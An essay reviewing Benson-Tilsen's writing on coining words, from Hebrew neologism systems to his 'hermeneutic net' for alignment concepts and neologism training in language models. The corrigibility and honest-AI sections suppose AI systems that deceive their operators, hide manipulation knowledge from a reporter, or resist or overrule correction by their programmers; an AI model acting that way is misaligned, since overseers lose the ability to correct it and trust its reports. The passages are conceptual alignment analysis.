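In the comments on the essay, a reader tried out its advice and chose "oobleck", the name of a mixture that flows when you handle it gently and stiffens when you hit it, to describe personal boundaries that are soft until somebody pushes too hard. Another commenter had already chosen the same word for the way an idea can become more definite when you test it. They found the metaphor independently, which is good evidence that it comes readily to mind. It also shows how two people could coin the same word and then misunderstand each other.

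Other groups also coin words collectively, but with different aims. According to Language Log's *Archive for Neologisms*, the Bureau of Linguistical Reality is assembling a vocabulary for people's experience of climate change. Mordictionary, which is more playful than what Benson-Tilsen has in mind, has its own Discord server and invites entries that are "creative, weird, specific" but also have usable definitions.

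### Earlier coiners

Benson-Tilsen partly agrees with critics who think that anyone who sets out to construct words will miss the constraints of a living language, since a coiner needs to hear how people use a word before knowing whether it suits them. But he points out that the nineteenth-century scholar William Whewell deliberately coined "scientist", "linguistics", "ion", "anode" and "cathode". Whewell supplied the last three to Michael Faraday, who had asked for help in naming what he saw in his electrical experiments. Faraday's request was close to the kind Benson-Tilsen wants people to make, although one skilled correspondent was enough to answer it.

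Institutions coin words too. The Hawaiian Lexicon Committee makes words for modern Hawaiian and carefully considers how each will fit the language. Chemistry has the most systematic names, with rules that tie a compound's name to its structure. Biologists also follow an extensive code, but it lets whoever first publishes a new species choose most of its name.

Benson-Tilsen doesn't think these examples show much of a shared craft. Chemical naming rules help only with naming chemicals. Programmers name things all day, but mostly by stringing existing words together, and they may not understand the names when they return to their own code months later. Scientists seem to have some craft, but he asks where anyone has written it down. His own references include at least part of an answer, a 1959 book on Greek and Latin in scientific terminology. The book would help with choosing a root, but he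 also wants help working out an idea that isn't yet clear.

### A machine that coins Hebrew words

The best measurements of coining come from Hebrew. Members of the public ask the Academy of the Hebrew Language to replace foreign words, and a committee of scholars discusses each request and proposes a replacement. *Coming to Terms* (Mizrahi, Yardeni Seelig and Shahaf, 2020) describes a computer system that imitates this process, and compares the system's words with those of the Academy and ordinary speakers.

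Most Hebrew words combine a root, usually three consonants, with a pattern of vowels and other letters that often indicates a kind of thing. To coin a Hebrew word for "palette", the system searches dictionary definitions for important words and finds "color", "mix" and "board". It translates these into Hebrew and extracts their roots. It then uses related terms to choose a suitable pattern, in this case one used for instruments. Combining this pattern with the root for "color" gives "matsbe'a". A neural network corrects irregular forms, a statistical model discards words that don't look Hebrew enough, and a last step removes those that sound like existing words. The system also makes compounds and blends.

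These steps resemble Benson-Tilsen's, from the short phrase to the morphemes to the checks on sound and confusion. They leave out the part about need, because the user has already decided what to name.

Mizrahi and colleagues chose 20 foreign words that the Academy had discussed. Four students had two minutes to suggest replacements for each, then saw the system's output and had one more minute. In an online survey, 177 Hebrew speakers rated the suggestions for suitability, likability and creativity. On a combined measure, the Academy's best suggestion beat the students' best for 70% of the words. The students did slightly better on creativity. In comparisons between single suggestions, the system's words beat the Academy's 35–40% of the time.

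This is some evidence that coining is a skill, but the Academy's scholars also had far more time and could discuss their ideas. They weren't consistently good, either. They produced 56% of the suggestions in the top quarter of the ranking, but also 33% of those in the bottom quarter, compared with 14% for the students.

After the students saw the system's output, their best suggestion beat the Academy's for 45% of the words, up from 30%. Their best combined score rose for 35% of the words and couldn't have fallen for any, because Mizrahi and colleagues took the best suggestion from before or after. The students also had an extra minute, and nobody got that minute without seeing the output. But in trial runs people had slowed down a lot after the first minute, and some of the later words clearly drew on the system's output. For "guardhouse", students took a rare root the system had proposed,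 joined it to a better pattern, and got "zkifiyah", which scored highest on the combined measure.

The system did badly with connotations. For "deodorant" it proposed a compound meaning roughly "sweat thwarter", which was accurate but strongly disliked. For "periphery" it used roots meaning "margin" and "out", which could offend people who live in such areas. The Academy had the same trouble with "periphery", and dropped it after a public outcry over suggestions based on "margin".

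The ratings also record first impressions. Decades of experience have not made it easy to predict which of the Academy's words the public will adopt. Some catch on at once, some take years, and some never do.

This system is much cruder than current chatbots, which can probably do better. The more recent evidence is thinner, because it is one anecdote and a chatbot helped to write the favourable assessment. Rips (2026), a guest post on Language Log credited jointly to Google's Gemini, argues that an unfamiliar word produced by a language model follows the ordinary rules of English word formation, but grants that most such words never become established.

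### Effort, craft and jargon

The Hebrew results fit Benson-Tilsen's concession that the case for shared effort is stronger than the case for a shared craft. The students did better when they had roots they hadn't thought of, but there is no sign that they became better at coining the next word. When critics call coining a hodgepodge of morphemes and metaphors with nothing to teach, he says they might be right but asks how they know, and they could equally ask how he knows there is something to teach. His reasons for thinking so are that he feels like a beginner at certain skills and that linguists know many relevant things he doesn't.

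A group that coins many words would also create a problem for outsiders. One commenter on *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists* warned that a community whose members all use obscure jargon, especially terms that are hard to look up, will seem inaccessible and elitist. Benson-Tilsen accepts that there is a trade-off and thinks groups should treat the space for new words as a limited resource. But he expects anyone who really wants to join a field to learn or coin the words it needs.

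He finds it harder to dismiss a subtler worry, which he credits to Yulia Ponomarenko. Newcomers feel pressure to use the local terms, and may learn to produce the right sentences without grasping what the terms mean. Newcomers won't notice, because the sentences sound right. This would worsen the verbal overshadowing he hopes to avoid. He suggests turning words back into concrete examples, and hopes that newcomers will feel free to say they don't understand. A newcomer who wants to be accepted may find that hard.

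An experienced member who has coined a private word for an idea may refuse to treat it as the same idea that others are discussing under another name, because they want to keep their own understanding of it. Benson-Tilsen says he doesn't know what, if anything, to do about this problem.

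## Revising the words used for minds and alignment

Benson-Tilsen's method for coining words suits someone who has an idea but no name for it. When the subject is minds, he thinks people often lack the idea too. In his essay on coining, he asks readers to imagine having no words for anything mental. They could still say that a woman was walking in a straight line, and step out of her way. But they couldn't explain why everyone was suddenly buying toilet paper, because the explanation is that people believe there will be a shortage. He thinks everyone is still in this position when trying to explain how a mind, or something within it, determines what happens in the world.

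His companion essay, *A hermeneutic net for agency* (tsvibt, 2023), applies this to alignment. He argues that every promising approach starts from pretheoretical concepts, meaning everyday ideas such as honesty or wanting that nobody has made precise. Researchers can keep using such a concept loosely, replace it with a formal one that captures part of it, or drop it. Dropping it is sometimes right, as with anger, since he sees no promise in trying to build an AI that never feels it. But he doesn't think researchers can drop wanting, because a very useful AI will choose its actions for their consequences. Researchers then have to ask what determines which consequences it aims for. The most prominent formal substitute for wanting is a utility function, which gives each possible state of the world a score. He thinks it captures only some of what people need from the everyday idea.

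People also assume, without noticing, that other minds work like their own. When Benson-Tilsen tries to imagine being a bat, he pictures a ghostly cloud of points in three-dimensional space. Bats probably do think in three dimensions, but he took the idea from his own way of seeing. Someone who didn't notice this assumption would struggle to say how a bat's sense of space could differ from a human's.

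### A plan for an honest AI

Benson-Tilsen illustrates the problem with a fictional dialogue between Ḥaḥam and Rasha, whose names are Hebrew for "wise" and "wicked". Ḥaḥam wants to make an AI honest so that people can ask it what its plans would lead to and reject any with bad results. Rasha replies that unless the AI is already aiming at good results, all its plans will be bad, and that rejecting them all leaves an AI that is "aligned only in the sense that a literal sponge is aligned". Ḥaḥam then suggests asking the AI what it is trying to do, so that people can correct its aims.

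Rasha asks how Ḥaḥam would make the AI honest. Ḥaḥam would train a second system, a reporter, to find where the AI stores facts and read them off. Rasha objects that people can train the reporter only on facts they can check, such as where the cheese is in a maze, and that it may fail on ideas new to humanity. Such ideas would also be hard to explain. A chess beginner who has never heard of a pawn chain, a line of pawns that protect one another, can't follow a grandmaster's plan to weaken one until somebody teaches them the concept. And if people delete whatever the reporter labels as knowledge of how to manipulate humans, the AI may develop equivalent knowledge in a form the reporter doesn't recognize.

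Honesty was attractive because an honest person speaks from the same point of view from which they think and plan. An AI that was honest in this sense would reveal whatever was driving its plans. A separate reporter has a different point of view, so Ḥaḥam's plan lost this feature when he added the reporter. Benson-Tilsen has Ḥaḥam reply that research has to start somewhere and that clarity will come with the work. Benson-Tilsen agrees, but thinks Ḥaḥam can no longer tell whether he is still working toward his original goal.

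Benson-Tilsen wrote both sides of the dialogue, and he says that researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge seem well aware that their concepts are problematic. So the dialogue shows how someone could make this mistake, but not how often people do. It's also unclear whether anybody could build what Ḥaḥam first had in mind. His intuition assumes a mind so unified that it always acts as if a given proposition were true, or always acts as if it were false. People often aren't that unified, and an AI might not be either.

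### Obstacles to better concepts

Trying to improve one concept raises questions about related concepts. Suppose a researcher wants a better concept of corrigibility, the property of an AI system that accepts correction because it treats its own design as possibly flawed. A corrigible agent ought to be one that "doesn't optimize to deceive the operators". To use this as a test, the researcher needs to know what optimizing is. If it means steering the world into a small set of possible states, the researcher has to ask what counts as the world. The agent's own thoughts must count, because the operators might inspect them, and the agent could then deceive the operators by how it thinks. Benson-Tilsen compares this to Indra's net, an infinite net with a jewel at every knot, in which each jewel reflects all the others. A researcher who pursues every related question ends up with too many to answer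 any of them.

People also stretch old concepts to cover a gap. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the open one. On a common view of rational choice, you should take both, since the money is already there or not, but people who take only the closed box end up richer. Benson-Tilsen speculates that timeless decision theory, a rival account of rational choice, came from noticing that the supposedly irrational choice does better and that the arguments against it are weak. He thinks people more often call such cases weird or impossible and go on as before.

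The last obstacle is that some improvements may need several changes at once. If each change alone would make a set of concepts worse, someone who revises one concept at a time and keeps only the improvements will never reach the better set. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a bouldering move in which the climber lets go of most or all of the holds, jumps, and has to catch several new ones together.

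He calls this a conjecture, and admits that science and mathematics make progress in the ordinary way. He says good examples are hard to give, because each takes a long inquiry to find and may make no sense to anyone else. This makes the conjecture very hard to test. Timeless decision theory doesn't seem to be an example, since on his account it began when someone took a couple of puzzles seriously.

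### How the net would work

Benson-Tilsen would analyse about a hundred concepts at once, from "agency" and "belief" to "boundary" and "probability", taking each just far enough to make it useful for work on the others. Someone asking what a decision is, for example, would find the examples and intuitions about "action" already laid out. This applies the "hermeneutic circle", an idea from the study of interpretation, in which understanding a text changes how a reader sees its context, and the new context changes how they understand the text. He calls the method untested and "the first obvious thing to try".

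For a single concept, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Start with a promising idea, and choose a concept in it that could strengthen or destroy the hope.
2. Collect examples, counterexamples and cases where it's unclear whether the concept even applies. Compare the everyday intuitions with any formal definitions.
3. Collect the demands on the concept, including statements that ought to be true of it, and look for conflicts. Ask whether you could do without it.
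4. Generate replacements, and make new words for the worthwhile ones.
5. Restate the old examples and propositions using the new concept. See whether they are clearer, and what they now require of neighbouring concepts.

Benson-Tilsen added the question about doing without the concept after Mateusz Bagiński pointed out that analysing something may bias you toward keeping it.

The instructions are weakest at the fourth step, which begins "Make concepts, somehow." He suggests describing the same thought repeatedly with different emphasis, or writing out a long concrete situation and trying to compress it. He accepts that the hardest part is coming up with anything both new and useful. The scale is also daunting, since a hundred concepts make 4,950 pairs. He says that only a few of the connections are essential, but to find them a researcher would need the good judgement about these concepts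 that the net is supposed to provide.

Corrigibility is one of the essay's main examples. The promising idea is an agent that sees itself as incomplete and its programmers as trying to complete it, and that checks with them before doing anything drastic. Benson-Tilsen describes this in two ways. In the first, the agent believes that it is flawed and that its ways of correcting its flaws are flawed too. In the second, it treats the human as part of itself, and so accepts correction as self-correction. He also supplies the requirement about deception, and reports that utility functions and other formal proposals each capture only some of the properties he wants.

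The essay stops there without proposing a replacement. The next step would be to look for cases that distinguish the two accounts. An agent that believed it was deeply flawed, but that its programmers were even worse, would fit the first account and still resist correction. Another agent might regard its programmers as part of itself and overrule them, as a person overrules a craving, and it would fit the second account. So perhaps "corrigible" should be split into "[self-doubting]" and "[corrector-trusting]", using Benson-Tilsen's square brackets for provisional terms.

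Restating the demand about deception is useful because it shows that the demand depends mostly on trust, since a self-doubting agent could still deceive programmers it considered foolish. "Trust" isn't among the concepts Benson-Tilsen lists, so it would have to be added to the net. But this result takes only ordinary analysis of one concept, and it's a long way from a design for an AI. It gives no reason to think that anyone must prepare the other ninety-nine concepts first.

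### Can a word come before its idea?

Benson-Tilsen says that in the net "the word could come first". The word would stand for whatever idea the thinker will have after learning to think better about the subject. Yet a few months earlier he advised against "being satisfied with making words for muddled ideas".

The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. He warns against being satisfied with such a word, which leaves room for using one along the way. The earlier essay also compares a new word to a seed around which a crystal grows, and says that a word for a provisional idea should bring back the questions behind it. For example, someone who doesn't yet know what makes an agent accept correction might well need to write about it, and the provisional word would then label that question.

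This works only as long as people remember that the question is open, which they can't tell from the form of an ordinary word. Benson-Tilsen already worries that newcomers will learn to use a term fluently without grasping it, and the danger would be greater if the coiner hadn't grasped it either. He gives no procedure for marking a word as provisional or for retiring it later. Square brackets would mark provisional words in writing, but people would eventually tire of typing them.

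### Four words for novelty

Benson-Tilsen had tried coining terms for minds before he wrote either essay. In January 2023 he finished a set of research notes on the ways in which something new can relate to the mind that acquires it. tsvibt (2023), in *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty*, illustrates the terms with examples from programming and language:

| Term | How the new thing relates to the mind | In programming | In language |
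|---|---|---|---|
| Endosystemic | It fits in as existing parts do | Adding a function (a subroutine) | A new word |
| Diasystemic | It consists of coordinated changes to many existing parts | Reorganizing a program in another style that reveals its structure | A new grammatical construction |
| Parasystemic | It forms a tightly connected part of its own, with loose ties to the rest | Using a library, a ready-made collection of code | Scientific jargon |
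| Ectosystemic | It stays outside, barely connected | Exchanging data with a separate system | Meeting a foreign language |

The terms help explain how his two later essays differ. In the essay on coining, he says he is interested in endosystemic additions to a language. The net, which would change many related concepts together, is an attempt at something diasystemic.

The prefixes are Greek for "within", "through", "beside" and "outside", so readers who know them can roughly guess the words' meanings. The terms are most useful in Benson-Tilsen's discussion of physics, where they let him make a claim briefly. He suspects that the move from Newtonian to quantum mechanics is parasystemic for most people, because they keep everyday intuition, Newtonian mechanics and quantum mechanics side by side and use each where it works. People sometimes cite the move instead as a change to a whole way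 of thinking, which would make it diasystemic.

But the words sound alike, and the last two differ mainly in degree. The four matching prefixes also make the terms look like separate categories, though Benson-Tilsen says he means overlapping regions. He needed a fifth term, "systemopoetic", for creoles, the full languages that can develop from pidgins. He also offers plainer synonyms, such as "cross-cutting" for "diasystemic". "Cross-cutting" would work in most sentences, so at least one of the four terms seems to fail his own test of need.

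A commenter suggested that when speakers of mutually unintelligible languages live side by side, their languages are ectosystemic to each other, and the pidgin they develop is parasystemic. Benson-Tilsen replied that a pidgin is too unstable to count as much of a novelty, and that using one makes the established languages parasystemic to each other. The terms helped them find a disagreement, even though they applied the terms differently. Benson-Tilsen used "endosystemic" and "diasystemic" again in May 2023. Other writers don't seem to have adopted the terms, although people may use them in conversation or private notes.

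### How confused are people about agency?

One commenter on the hermeneutic net thought it covered far too much. Many of the listed concepts belong to established fields such as probability, logic and information theory, and the commenter saw no need for philosophers to redefine them. The commenter argued that researchers should concentrate on the subjects that are still confusing, such as agency, consciousness and ethics, and connect their theories to the established sciences. In the commenter's view, they should then test the theories by building AI agents that embody them and putting the agents in simulated worlds like Minecraft or The Sims. The commenter granted that the established theories might also be wrong, but thought that looking for errors in them was unlikely to be worth the effort.

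This would shorten the list and give researchers a way to find out that they are wrong, which the net lacks. But a concept can work well in its own field and still be unsuited to alignment. Economists use utility functions successfully, and Benson-Tilsen complains that these functions don't capture corrigibility. A simulation has a similar limit, because the experimenter has to decide what counts as corrigible behavior before measuring how often an agent shows it.

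A more basic objection is that people aren't that confused about agency. *We are confused about agency*, a LessWrong post from 2026, argues that the phrase in its title has become a sign of belonging to one school of AI safety research. Its author thinks there is about a 65% chance that the phrase is simply wrong. Economics, statistics, game theory and other fields have produced a large literature on agency that shares powerful ideas, and the author thinks it contains most of the necessary concepts. Agency may be like biological life, which has some general principles and many different mechanisms. The author would rather name specific confusions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

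Benson-Tilsen replied that he had searched several fields and found little. He argued that people could have said the same of biology before Darwin, and that even a biologist in 1900 lacked fundamental concepts, such as networks of genes that regulate one another. The comparison helps show that researchers in a field can know a lot and still lack important ideas. It gives less support to the net, because biologists discovered gene regulation through experiments, without first having to revise all their concepts together.

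The author also argued that designing one mind that works predictably may be much easier than understanding minds in general, just as programmers can write one verifiable program without being able to verify every program. Benson-Tilsen accepted that researchers may not need to understand all or most minds. Both agreed that existing concepts aren't enough for alignment, but the author thought that someone who wants to understand trust shouldn't aim to understand the nature of minds. Benson-Tilsen thought they have to, because an agent may change itself, and without a deep understanding of minds nobody can tell which of its features will last.

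In the same discussion Benson-Tilsen, who had by then left alignment research, named three November 2025 blog posts about values as continuing the net. That month he also published advice to alignment researchers, in which he still says they will have to gain new concepts and question even what truth and goodness are. In the comments he says that researchers have basically not addressed the question of what values are. But he considers the problem so hard that "human intelligence amplification is a better investment", and he thinks it is more important still to stop research that makes AI more capable. In 2023 he had introduced the net as a natural thing to try in order to solve many philosophical difficulties "relatively quickly". He hasn't withdrawn the claim that the concepts are missing, but he seems much less hopeful that people will find them in time without intelligence amplification.

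### Words shared with machines

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want people and AI systems to share new words. Their answer to the objection that existing words are enough resembles Benson-Tilsen's. They say that a long description may express any concept, but without the word "house" you would have to describe a house whenever you wanted to mention one. You also couldn't build "houseboat" or "courthouse" from the description.

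They also make an argument that bears on whether a word can come first. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a neural network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a new word would have reminded people that the network's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet worked out. An unfamiliar word would discourage the mistake about bats that Benson-Tilsen makes and tries to catch.

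Their method does start with the word. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a new word, put it into requests, and pair each request with a response they want and one they don't. Training adjusts only the new word's numbers until the model favours the wanted responses. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

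Hewitt and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemma model in three ways:

- **Length.** They asked for responses of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. With ordinary wording, Gemma never met the limits on the test questions. When they replaced "ensure" with a trained word, it met them much more often.
- **Variety.** They asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right one. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten. A word trained to produce varied answers raised Gemma's chances considerably.
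- **Quality.** They trained a word on responses that Gemma itself had scored highly. Asked for "extremely" good responses in this sense, it produced answers that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average. Asked for "extremely not" good ones, it averaged 3.2.

The last experiment comes closest to learning a concept from a machine, but its result is the least impressive. The gap in scores is modest. The word makes Gemma produce the responses it prefers, but people still have to work out what those responses have in common.

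A follow-up study asked the model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They measured success as the share of the gap closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

share closed = (score with the new word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

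For instance, Gemma's usual answers averaged 787 words and the short examples averaged 90. With the new word, answers averaged about 55 words, closing 105% of the gap. The word for long answers closed only 36%. The average across all seven concepts was 92%.

The researchers then asked Gemma to describe each word in English, and replaced the word in the request with its description. Descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average. For wrong answers, the description worked better than the word itself. This weakens the case that new words are necessary, since a few sentences of English did nearly as well. But the researchers already had English names for all seven concepts, so the results don't test the harder case of a machine concept that people have no name for.

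Gemma suggested a stranger synonym, "lack", for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a "machine-only synonym", because the models treat it as a request for brevity and people don't. They could detect its effect on the models by counting sentences, but there is no comparable test of whether two alignment researchers mean the same thing by "corrigible".
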